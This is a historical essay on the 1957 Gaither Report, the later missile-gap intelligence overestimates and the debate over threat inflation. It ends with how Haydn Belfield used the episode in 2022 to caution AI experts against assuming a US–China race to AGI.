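# The 1957 Gaither Report, threat inflation and the US–China AI race

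## What the panel told Eisenhower in 1957, and how he responded

The Gaither Report, officially titled *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, was a top-secret study that a panel of scientists, businessmen and former officials gave President Dwight D. Eisenhower on 7 November 1957. The panel warned that within about two years the Soviet Union might be able to destroy America's nuclear bombers on the ground with long-range missiles. The forecast fed belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Since 2022, writers on AI policy have used the episode to warn against threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. Their concern is the assumption that the United States is racing China to build advanced AI.

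American defence in 1957 relied on deterrence, the idea that the Soviet Union would not attack if it expected a ruinous attack in return. Most of the weapons for striking back were carried by the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which were kept at about thirty bases. Soviet bombers would take hours to reach those bases, so radar could give some warning, but an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take only about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November, four days before the panel reported. The satellites drew the public's attention, but the August test mattered more for security, as RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) points out.

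### The panel and its assignment

The study began before any of these launches. The National Security Council (NSC), where the president and his senior officials discuss defence and foreign policy, authorised it on 4 April 1957 as one of several inquiries into a federal programme of fallout shelters, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on its origins. The council wanted a "broad-brush opinion" on the value for money of protecting civilians with active defences, which shoot down attackers, and passive defences, chiefly shelters, which help people survive an attack.

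The panel ended up writing mostly about the deterrent value of American forces, though its text mentions the further request to study this almost in passing. Robert Sprague, who finished the job as director, gave a fuller account in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986). Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had just completed a study concluding that protecting SAC would save more lives than shelters would, because nobody was likely to attack a country whose bombers could survive and retaliate. Wohlstetter briefed H. Rowan Gaither, who chaired RAND's board and had just agreed to lead the panel, and pressed for a wider remit, which the panel accepted.

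Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, withdrew in September because of ill health. Sprague, the head of an electronics company, took over, with William Foster of the Olin-Mathieson chemical company as co-director. Their steering committee included Jerome Wiesner of MIT, the president of the Brookings Institution and a McKinsey consultant. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, and the banker John McCloy sat on an advisory group. More than ninety people took part, including Paul Nitze, a former State Department planner, and Herbert York, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory. The group was strong in engineering and management, but York later said in an interview for the National Security Archive that it had "very little real expertise" on what the Russians were doing.

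### The argument

The Security Resources Panel (1957), as the group was formally called, started with Soviet intentions. It wrote that nothing in Moscow's conduct since 1945 served "to refute" the view that Soviet aims were expansionist. This wording reverses the burden of proof by presuming expansionism unless the evidence refutes it. Few Americans would have objected in 1957, with the Berlin blockade and the Korean War in recent memory. But because the panel settled the question of intentions on the first page, it then had only to work out what the Soviet Union would be *able* to do.

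The panel estimated that the Soviet economy was a little over a third the size of America's and growing one and a half times as fast. The Soviet Union spent about $40 billion a year on its armed forces, roughly as much as the United States. If Soviet military spending kept rising as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed constant, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much as the United States within a decade.

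For Soviet military spending to go from parity to twice the American level in ten years, it had to grow about 7% a year while American spending stayed flat. If American spending instead grew at 3.5% a year, the rate the panel assumed for the American economy, the same Soviet growth would produce a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The Soviet economy was not much more than a third the size of the American one, so matching American spending already took around a quarter of Soviet output, against 8.5% in the United States. On the panel's own growth figures, the Soviet share would have had to rise to about 30%. That was possible, but the assumption of flat American spending was the weakest part of the projection, since American spending had jumped during the Korean War only a few years earlier. This makes the doubling more useful as a warning against keeping American spending flat than as a forecast.

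The panel said the Soviet Union had enough fissile material for at least 1,500 nuclear weapons, was already producing missiles with a range of 700 nautical miles, and had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". It judged that American air defences would not give civilians adequate protection and that existing civil defence would give them almost none. The country therefore depended on SAC. The panel warned that a surprise bomber raid could catch SAC's aircraft on the ground in a period of low tension, when crews were off alert, and that missiles would soon make the problem worse.

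An appendix turned this into a timetable of four periods, on the assumption that American programmes did not change.

| Period | What the panel expected | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | Both sides depend on bombers that a surprise attack could catch on the ground | Surprise could decide a war. Once SAC has an effective alert force, this may be the best time to negotiate |
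| B: to 1961 or 1962 | The Soviet Union probably has a "significant" ICBM force by 1959; the United States probably has neither a comparable force nor early warning of missiles | SAC "could be completely vulnerable" |
| C: to 1970–75 | Both sides have more ICBMs and early warning, and begin to acquire missile defences | An attack could be decisive against a country without fallout shelters |
| D: from 1970–75 | More accurate, faster-reacting missiles on both sides, and a continuing contest between offence and defence | "Extremely unstable equilibrium" |

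Period B is central to the report. The panel told Eisenhower that the next two years were critical and that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the country failed to act at once. The panel never defined a "significant" force, so its central forecast is hard to test.

One inference behind the timetable is also weaker than it looks. The panel noticed that Soviet factories had recently built few long-range jet bombers, and that Soviet medium bombers seemed to lack in-flight refuelling. It concluded that Moscow was probably accepting a temporary risk while it shifted its effort to missiles. The panel did not consider that the Soviet Union might just be building fewer intercontinental weapons than Washington feared, which would fit the same facts.

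### What the panel wanted done

The panel's "highest value" measures all concerned deterrence. It recommended raising the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and that of intermediate-range missiles (IRBMs), which could reach the Soviet Union only from overseas bases or submarines, from 60 to 240. It wanted the Navy to have about three times as many Polaris missile submarines as planned, and to have them at least a year sooner. SAC's bombers should be ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base, so that perhaps 500 could escape with their weapons aboard. The panel also wanted the bombers spread over more airfields, with blast-resistant shelters for many of the aircraft.

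The panel gave second priority to civilian protection, its original subject. It recommended better air defence, a system to protect cities against missiles, and fallout shelters for the whole population. It estimated that about half of an unprotected population would become casualties in a medium-sized attack, and that fallout shelters would save nearly half of those people. It said that building shelters strong enough to withstand blast could wait for research.

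The deterrent measures would cost $19.09 billion over the fiscal years 1959 to 1963 and the civilian measures $25.13 billion, for a total of $44.22 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year, so the full programme meant an average increase of about 23%, peaking at nearly a third in 1961. According to the panel's figures, existing taxes would just about cover the deterrent measures, but the full programme would put the budget in deficit in four of the five years.

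The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and how they were changing. It urged the government to use every available means of collecting intelligence, "even if some risks have to be taken". In a footnote a few pages earlier, however, the panel had conceded that its individual numbers were uncertain but called the general scale of Soviet achievement "well established". If the panel had as few solid facts as it later admitted, it should have defended that claim better.

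The panel also supported arms limitation, and after the timetable it stressed the importance of continuing to seek a dependable agreement. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the text in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, with a foreword that criticized the panel for having "entirely neglected" arms control as an answer to the missile threat. That criticism is too harsh, but it is fair about the report's emphasis, since arms limitation gets a couple of sentences and no proposal, while the missile programmes get numbers, dates and prices.

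### Did the panel count Soviet missiles?

Popular accounts often say that the panel relied on wildly inflated Air Force intelligence that put the number of Soviet ICBMs in the hundreds or even at a thousand. In another version, Wiesner and York predicted thousands. Nye (2022) writes in *This flawed government report triggered nuclear panic in Cold War* that they worked from estimates of Soviet factory floor space and that their numbers went into the report. The probable source is Annie Jacobsen's book *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015). In a passage that the blog post *BLUF (bottle line up front)* (2022) quotes, Jacobsen calls the figure the two men submitted "nothing more than a wild guess".

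The report gives no count of Soviet ICBMs, present or future, in its main text or its appendices. The appendix on missile forces deals with American missiles, and the appendix on active defence covers American radars and interceptors. When asked in 1986 about the intelligence that had proved so wrong, Sprague replied that the panel had been interested in the size of the Soviet military effort in dollars, not in exact missile numbers.

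The surviving evidence points more towards the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) than the Air Force as the source of the panel's picture of Soviet missiles, though the panel attributed its estimates to the intelligence community as a whole. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986), Wiesner recalled asking the CIA when the Soviet Union could have an operational force and being told that it could have a very large one. In the CIA's *Review of the Gaither Report* (1957), Allen Dulles, the agency's director, judged the report's overall impression of Soviet strength "substantially equivalent" to that of his own recent testimony to senators. He added that some panel members had received extensive CIA briefings.

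While the panel worked, the intelligence agencies' formal judgment was alarming but qualified. In *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957), they judged that the Soviet missile programme had a very high priority, but expected a shortage of electronic equipment to seriously restrict production until about 1958. Their special estimate on the ICBM, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), came in December, too late for the panel to use.

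So the popular claim is wrong about what the report contains. It is harder to say whether Air Force figures influenced the discussion behind it, since SAC had its own intelligence operation and Sprague saw it first-hand. But a bad number isn't needed to explain the panel's findings. The historian David Snead examined the panel's membership and evidence, and concluded that the findings owed as much to the members' preconceptions as to what they had studied. His *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* (1997) is the fullest treatment of the question among these works.

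### How Eisenhower responded

Eisenhower heard the findings at the NSC on 7 November. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), he asked what share of national output Americans could be expected to give up, and whether the programme would mean bringing back the economic controls his administration had abolished. He said the country must "neither become panicked" nor grow complacent. He remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but that his government could not.

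John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen's brother, objected more directly. He argued that the contest with Moscow was not only military. The Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American power was at its height, and it could gain again if weapons and shelters took the money needed for the economic side of the Cold War. He also warned that if Americans built shelters and their European allies could not, Washington could "write off" those allies. Dulles emphatically agreed that the country had to keep a force able to deter attack, but he disagreed about how much to buy beyond that.

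Sprague had kept his most sensitive finding for a smaller meeting in the president's office. He recalled that when he visited SAC headquarters in September, General Curtis LeMay showed him the results of a recent exercise, from which Sprague concluded that not one bomber would have taken off in the time that radar warning allowed. LeMay was unworried. He told Sprague that his own reconnaissance would show him the Soviets preparing an attack, and that he would strike first, whatever national policy was. (Wiesner remembered a milder remark, about giving the president the chance to change his mind.) According to the official summary of the private briefing, which is vaguer, a "relatively small number" of aircraft could have taken off that day, and SAC had since improved.

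Sprague's memory may be unreliable. He recalled that Eisenhower made no comment at the main meeting, but the minutes show that Eisenhower spoke repeatedly. He also recalled that within a week SAC had a third of its aircraft in the air around the clock, though in January the council was still asking for a report on whether to speed up SAC's reaction time.

The report did not stay secret for long. Some members feared that Eisenhower would shelve their main recommendations. According to Sprague, Foster and Nitze set out to force a decision, beginning with a dinner at Foster's house. On 20 December *The Washington Post* published an account by Chalmers Roberts that contained most of the recommendations. The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted the White House press secretary, James Hagerty, as protesting that some of the claims in circulation were "completely contrary to the report".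 Vice President Richard Nixon told the National Security Council on 6 January 1958 that the published versions were "fantastically worse" than the original. He saw little harm in releasing the recommendations, but had reservations about releasing the timetable because of how allies might react. Eisenhower did not release any part of the report.

At the same meeting James Killian, the president's new science adviser, asked the National Security Council the main question, whether the panel was right that SAC would be critically vulnerable to missiles in 1959 and 1960. He also compared the 600 ICBMs the panel recommended by mid-1963 with the 130 in existing defence plans.

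Shelters took up most of the next meeting, on 16 January. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1958), the civil defence chief, Leo Hoegh, was almost alone in defending them, at a cost of about $125 a person. Nixon doubted that the country could survive 40 million deaths any better than 60 million. The Budget Bureau estimated that adding shelters to the deterrent measures would produce a five-year deficit of $19 billion. The council declined to start a national shelter programme, though the minutes record that cost was not the deciding consideration. It accepted fallout protection as a principle of civil defence and asked an interdepartmental committee to recommend measures for carrying it out, with the timing, cost and financing of each.

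The military proposals fared better. The council scheduled a dozen follow-up reports on measures such as building more than 130 ICBMs, ordering more Polaris submarines and dispersing SAC's aircraft. The 1976 congressional foreword says the panel had no immediate effect beyond a slight rise in defence spending, whereas Snead says it helped shape changes in Eisenhower's policy. The minutes support Snead's view, at least on the military side, because they show that Eisenhower set aside the panel's sense of emergency but sent the individual measures through ordinary review.

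Allen Dulles also gave Eisenhower evidence that the panel had not had, reporting that the Soviet Union had tested no ICBM since early September. Eisenhower, "shooting from the hip", guessed that the missile was in trouble, since in his experience testing grew more frequent as a weapon neared completion. York had shared the panel's alarm, but he came to think that the panel "went overboard" about Soviet capabilities and that Eisenhower had been right for the right reasons.

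The full text stayed secret for fifteen years. *The New York Times* asked for it in 1972 under new classification rules, but the NSC refused (Gwertzman, 1973, *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.*). The newspaper appealed to a review committee chaired by John Eisenhower, the late president's son. On 10 January 1973 the committee overruled the NSC and released everything except a few lines about detecting submarines.

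## How the missile gap grew and collapsed, and what it left behind

The counts of Soviet missiles that contributed to the missile gap came from the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which recorded the American intelligence agencies' agreed judgments and any dissents. The Gaither panel had given no count. The agencies first credited the Soviet Union with a huge missile force on 12 November 1957, five days after Eisenhower met the panel, and took almost four years to correct the mistake.

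| Date of estimate | What the agencies judged | Launchers the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| August 1958 | Could have 100 ICBMs in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | Probably 50–100 launchers already, and 100–200 by mid-1962 | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
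| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers, with little increase in the coming months | 4 |

Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, collected most of these figures in 1968 for the incoming Nixon administration, in a paper that survives as the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The right-hand column comes from an internal CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in September 1961, so the gap was roughly ten to one in America's favour.

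The September 1961 estimate that the agencies gave President Kennedy put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and Stoertz noted that even this was "somewhat high". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, later wrote that the estimate said exactly four missiles. Four is the correct figure, but analysts reached it only later, when they went back over the whole Soviet programme.

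The CIA overestimated the future Soviet missile force, though by less than the Air Force did. In August 1960 the agencies disagreed so badly that they printed three forecasts for mid-1963. The director of the CIA preferred 400 ICBMs, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The actual number of launchers was 91, so the CIA director's figure was more than four times the actual number. These estimates don't fit another common version of the story, in which the CIA knew the truth and the Air Force exaggerated, or Day's claim in *Of myths and missiles* that CIA analysts put the Soviet force at no more than a dozen.

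### Why the estimates were too high

Part of the trouble was that people confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it was likely to build. Until 1960 the agencies mostly estimated what it could build. Politicians and journalists then compared that figure with the number of missiles the United States planned to have, as Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that for the first time he had an estimate of what the Soviets probably would do. Some senators suspected a trick, and Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by demanding to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick".

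But this confusion explains only part of the error, because the February 1960 forecast gave a probable figure and was still 35 to 50 times too high.

There was also very little evidence on deployment. American radar and listening posts could follow Soviet missile tests, but they could not find missile bases. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, conceded in February 1961 that on production and deployment "we are on very different ground". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the threat was too important to leave them out.

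The little evidence there was pointed to a small Soviet programme. By August 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, complained to Allen Dulles that this could not be right, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests, but by the same reasoning he could have concluded that the forecast was too high. In 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and rated none of the others as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale.

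The analysts nevertheless decided that the failure to find missiles did not show that there were none. They had a reasonable argument, since the U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, one of the suspected sites. But a search that keeps finding nothing should lower an estimate even when it is incomplete. Suppose that ten bases existed, and that American aircraft had photographed a quarter of the places where they might be. If a photograph always revealed a base, the chance of seeing none would be about 6%. Camouflage and poor pictures would raise that figure, but the failed searches were still some evidence for a lower estimate.

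The analysts relied on assumptions about Soviet aims rather than on evidence. Fred Kaplan traces this habit to an earlier scare, the "bomber gap", in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint. Air Force analysts had calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to hit its presumed targets, and the agencies forecast about 500 bombers. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers of Soviet Bison bombers and found that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, the agencies kept the assumption about Soviet aims but forecast 500 missiles instead of bombers. The Gaither panel had reasoned similarly when it took the shortage of Soviet bombers as a sign of a shift to missiles.

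Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a better one. The SS-6 was a good space rocket, but it was an awkward weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities, and used a fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. The historian Timothy Naftali gave another reason at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. He said Soviet records show that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to move money from the military to consumers, and that Moscow was not seeking the ability to strike first.

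A comparison with Britain supports the view that assumptions mattered a great deal. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but different assumptions, and they judged the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately. However, they did relatively poorly on shorter-range missiles, so it would be wrong to credit them with a better method overall.

Institutional interests also played a part. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, consistently gave lower estimates. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, took Lanphier's complaint to Eisenhower. Cramer argues in *National security panics* that politics explains the public alarm better than uncertainty does, because public fear peaked in 1960, when uncertainty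 had fallen sharply from its high just after Sputnik. *The Missile Gap*, a dissertation that treats the affair as a moral panic, places more weight on ordinary people's initial worry about Sputnik and argues that elites exploited it later.

Cramer's point about timing is strong when applied to the public. It explains the secret estimates less well, since the CIA had no missile program of its own to promote and was still badly wrong. Interests seem to explain the differences between the agencies better than they explain the error the agencies shared.

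Finally, Khrushchev was bluffing. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun. CIA analysts believed him. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The historian John Prados told an audience at the Kennedy Library that Moscow had recruited an American army colonel with access to the estimates, so Khrushchev may have known how well the bluff was working.

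### How the gap closed

The first successful American spy satellite, part of the Corona programme, returned its film in August 1960. It produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. This did not settle the argument at once, because to show that missiles were absent, analysts needed pictures of nearly everywhere a missile could be.

Other evidence helped explain the pictures. In October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded at the Soviet test range and killed the commander of the rocket forces. Test launches in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were developing a second generation of missiles, which suggested why they had built so few of the first. That spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the Americans and British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

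The agencies still moved cautiously. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, and gave "our sense of the tempo of the program" as a main reason. The Army and Navy thought the Soviets had only "a few", while the Air Force thought they had at least 120. Better photographs over the summer identified two missile complexes and ruled out many suspected ones. In early September an outside panel concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads. The agencies issued their new estimate on 21 September, with the Air Force still dissenting.

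### What the United States built

By this time the American build-up was well under way. Under Eisenhower the Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and kept some of them on alert, in the air or on the ground, much as the Gaither panel had wanted, but it refused to build blast-proof shelters for them. According to Kaplan, it refused because shelters would have weakened the case for more and newer bombers, whereas alerts and dispersal strengthened it. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, a few months before the first Soviet one went on duty.

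In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no sign of a missile gap. In March Kennedy still asked Congress to expand the missile force further, by paying for a total of 29 Polaris submarines and doubling the capacity for producing Minuteman, a new ICBM that crews could launch within minutes. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs (1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II) and 656 Polaris missiles in 41 submarines. The Gaither panel had asked for 600 ICBMs, which had looked extravagant in 1957.

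Morton Halperin, a political scientist, studied the report while it was still secret and concluded in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961) that it had played a modest role in these events. He pointed out that the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council had often discussed most of its ideas before the panel reported, and continued to do so afterwards. He also compared it with NSC 68, a 1950 plan for rearmament that President Truman used to justify a much larger budget once the Korean War had begun. The Gaither Report might have served the same purpose if Eisenhower had responded to Sputnik with a large increase in spending, but he did not. But Halperin found that some of its proposals went into the 1958 reorganisation of the Defense Department.

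David Snead credits the panel with more influence on Eisenhower's policy. The two views are close, since a report can speed up measures that officials are already considering. Neither gives much reason to think the panel determined the size of the final force. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces the size of Kennedy's missile programme mainly to domestic politics and to bargaining with Congress and the Air Force, which had wanted several thousand ICBMs.

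Sputnik made the public receptive to talk of a missile gap, the estimates supplied the numbers, and Kennedy committed himself to acting on them in the 1960 campaign. The panel's main independent contribution was to draw attention to SAC's vulnerability. It may also have had some influence through Nitze, Wiesner and Foster, members who all served under Kennedy, though Wiesner used his position to tell him that the gap was a fiction. In 1967 President Johnson told a private gathering that satellite photographs had shown how far off the guesses were, and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

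### Was it threat inflation?

An overestimate is not necessarily threat inflation. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, an article about the case for invading Iraq, offered a test for telling the two apart. In his view, any one of the following is enough:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible
- a consistent pattern of worst-case claims about matters that have little to do with one another
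- a double standard in judging intelligence that favours the worst case
- circular reasoning, such as inferring weapons from hostile intentions and hostile intentions from the weapons

Thrall and Cramer, who edited a book on the subject, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what disinterested analysis would justify. Their definition requires an intent to cause alarm, whereas under Kaufmann's test even a sincere analyst could inflate a threat.

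The panel's forecast was plausible by the standards of the time, because the intelligence agencies were about to publish something at least as alarming. The panel did lean towards the worst case on several separate matters, including Soviet spending, Soviet intentions and the missing bombers, which comes close to Kaufmann's second criterion. But it also admitted how little it knew, recommended better intelligence, and wrote for the president rather than the public. The report looks more like an honest overestimate with a strong bias than like threat inflation. Some members' later lobbying is closer to what Thrall and Cramer describe, although those members apparently believed what they said.

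The intelligence agencies kept their estimates secret, printed dissents, and lowered their figures as evidence accumulated, so there is little sign that they were trying to alarm anyone. But their reasoning was circular. They assumed that Moscow wanted a force able to disarm the United States, derived the number of weapons from that assumption, and did not reconsider it when the first set of weapons failed to appear. This counts against them on Kaufmann's criteria, but it differs from what he thought happened in 2002–03, when officials selected intelligence to suit a policy they had already chosen.

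The case for threat inflation is strongest against the Air Force. In June 1961 its intelligence chief reasoned that the Soviets needed clear military superiority to achieve a communist world, and treated this need as the main factor in how many missiles they would build. Combining this with Soviet secrecy and the gaps in American coverage, he estimated 120 launchers or more. Some SAC intelligence officers went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and monasteries. If an analyst treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment, a search that finds nothing cannot lower the estimate. The Air Force had also kept its list of suspected sites from the other agencies until a joint committee asked for it. None of this proves that its officers were insincere, and Thielmann is right that their motives are hard to establish.

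**Kennedy.** Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960, but he could not have told him that there was no gap, because the CIA did not know it. Critics often cite the briefing as evidence that Kennedy knew the gap was false. The official forecast that summer still predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and Stoertz confirms that it had barely changed by the election. When Kennedy asked how American missiles compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Even so, Kennedy said on television in October that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in the early 1960s, presenting a disputed forecast as a certainty in a deliberate effort to create concern. As president he joked on tape about having been one of those who "put that myth around".

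The best defence of the alarmists is that SAC was vulnerable and the evidence was poor. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, defends the Gaither Report on similar grounds, arguing that reducing risk is central to a defence department's work. This argument has some merit, because in 1957 nobody could rule out a large Soviet force, and underestimating it might have been catastrophic. Even analysts who tried to allow for error could be misled. After 1958 RAND's strategists saw only Air Force and SAC figures, so they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious. They didn't know that some other agencies expected only about 50.

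However, this defence justifies some measures much better than others. Alert crews, dispersed bombers and early warning made sense even if the Soviets had few missiles, because a surprise attack by bombers could also have caught SAC on the ground. Poor evidence was also an excellent reason to build satellites. The 1,000 Minuteman missiles are much harder to justify this way, particularly because the administration settled on that number after learning that the gap did not exist.

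There is also evidence that American forecasts have sometimes underestimated a rival's strength. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, whose work on SAC had helped redirect the Gaither panel, published *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries gave Congress during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that they had been too low year after year. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

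Wohlstetter was not neutral, and by starting after 1961 he left out the largest overestimate. His finding is still strong evidence against treating the missile gap as typical. Forecasters could count existing launchers from satellite photographs, but they also had to predict how many more launchers Soviet leaders would decide to build, which the photographs could not show.

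## How the report became a warning about AI races

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, brought the Gaither Report into the AI debate in May 2022. He wrote about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who work on AI risk exchange ideas. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) pairs the report with a letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The argument goes like this:

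1. In both periods, able and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy to a decisive weapon.
2. The enemy was not sprinting, "sprint" being Belfield's word for a crash national programme to get a technology before a rival does. Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942, and Soviet leaders decided in 1958 against a large force of early ICBMs.
3. The experts' advocacy and work therefore sped up a dangerous technology without deterring anyone.
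4. AI experts could make the same mistake about China.

Belfield was thinking of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He feared that experts would come to believe in an "AGI gap" and call for an American sprint. For scale, he noted that the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output in its peak year, a share equal to about $84 billion a year when he wrote.

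There is good evidence that the rivals were not racing. German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the German army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Soviet decision on missiles is just as well established.

The claim that the experts sped up the weapons is weaker. Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that fear of the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. But his own timeline includes a failed American missile test in June 1957, five months before the Gaither panel reported, so the United States was already developing ICBMs. Halperin also found that the report had only modest influence on what followed. Fear of a gap probably did more to enlarge the American missile force than to bring it forward.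 The Einstein–Szilárd letter also had little immediate effect. Belfield told a reader that Washington did little until 1941, when a visiting scientist from Britain persuaded American colleagues to push for a bomb.

### Ellsberg at RAND

Belfield took much of his account of the missile gap from *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when the secret forecasts of Soviet missiles were at their most alarming. He worked seventy hours a week, reading classified studies late into the night. He and another analyst, both in their late twenties, didn't join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. When his former Harvard adviser accused him of selling out, he replied that he would gladly do the work without pay.

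Ellsberg's colleagues thought they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president did. They argued bluntly, talked about nothing else at lunch, and felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". Belfield found them strikingly similar to the community of people worried about AI, some of whom had told him the same things about pensions and working for free.

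The resemblance is a reason for humility, but it is weak evidence that AI experts are wrong, because people facing a real emergency would behave in much the same way. Ellsberg's account of how he changed his mind is more useful. In 1961 he learned how few missiles the Soviets had. To gain the power to disarm the United States, they would have had to build missiles quickly between 1959 and 1962, and he realised they had chosen not to. This "virtually demolished" his belief that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest.

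### The three lessons and the objections to them

Belfield's main lesson was that experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before calling for a sprint themselves. He suggested watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power is located and how people use it, and what governments spend. He also wanted experts to be wary of secrecy, which can protect a false belief from criticism, and to remember that governments need them to build these technologies.

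Readers raised several objections in the comments. Christian Ruhl argued that Belfield was judging with hindsight. He said nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the Manhattan Project. Belfield agreed that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible, but replied that better intelligence would still have helped and that the build-up continued after the Americans learned the truth.

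Ruhl's point is a serious objection to demanding high confidence. Suppose a sprint adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, a rival's victory would be half as bad as the catastrophe, and sprinting would certainly prevent that victory. The sprint is then worth the risk if the rival has more than a 10% chance of winning without it. So someone could reasonably favour a sprint while thinking the rival probably isn't racing. But if the sprint adds twenty points to the chance of catastrophe, the threshold rises to 40%. The right standard of proof therefore depends on how dangerous the sprint is, and Belfield and his critics could disagree about that danger even if they agreed about the history.

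Another reader objected that two chosen cases cannot show a general pattern. Belfield had mentioned underestimates too, such as the American forecast that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they did not affect his conclusions. He accepted that the essay could not show how often mistaken races happen. He had wanted to give machine learning researchers a memorable story that would prompt them to check. On this reading, the Gaither Report is an example of something that can go wrong.

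A third objection was that the scientists had used their power effectively in the service of a false belief, rather than giving it up. Belfield explained that he meant experts shouldn't join the call for a sprint just because it seems inevitable, and that they can leave if they find that the race isn't real. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and nobody else did. Belfield's explanation makes the lesson clearer, but experts still have to know whether the race is real before they can use their power well.

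Rotblat's case also complicates the lesson about secrecy. Officials threatened to deport him if he revealed why he was leaving, and Belfield used this to show how officials suppress doubts. But a reader pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Secrecy therefore doesn't explain why they stayed, and commitment to a half-finished project probably explains more. The missile gap is better evidence for Belfield's point about secrecy, since secrecy kept the lower estimates from RAND's analysts.

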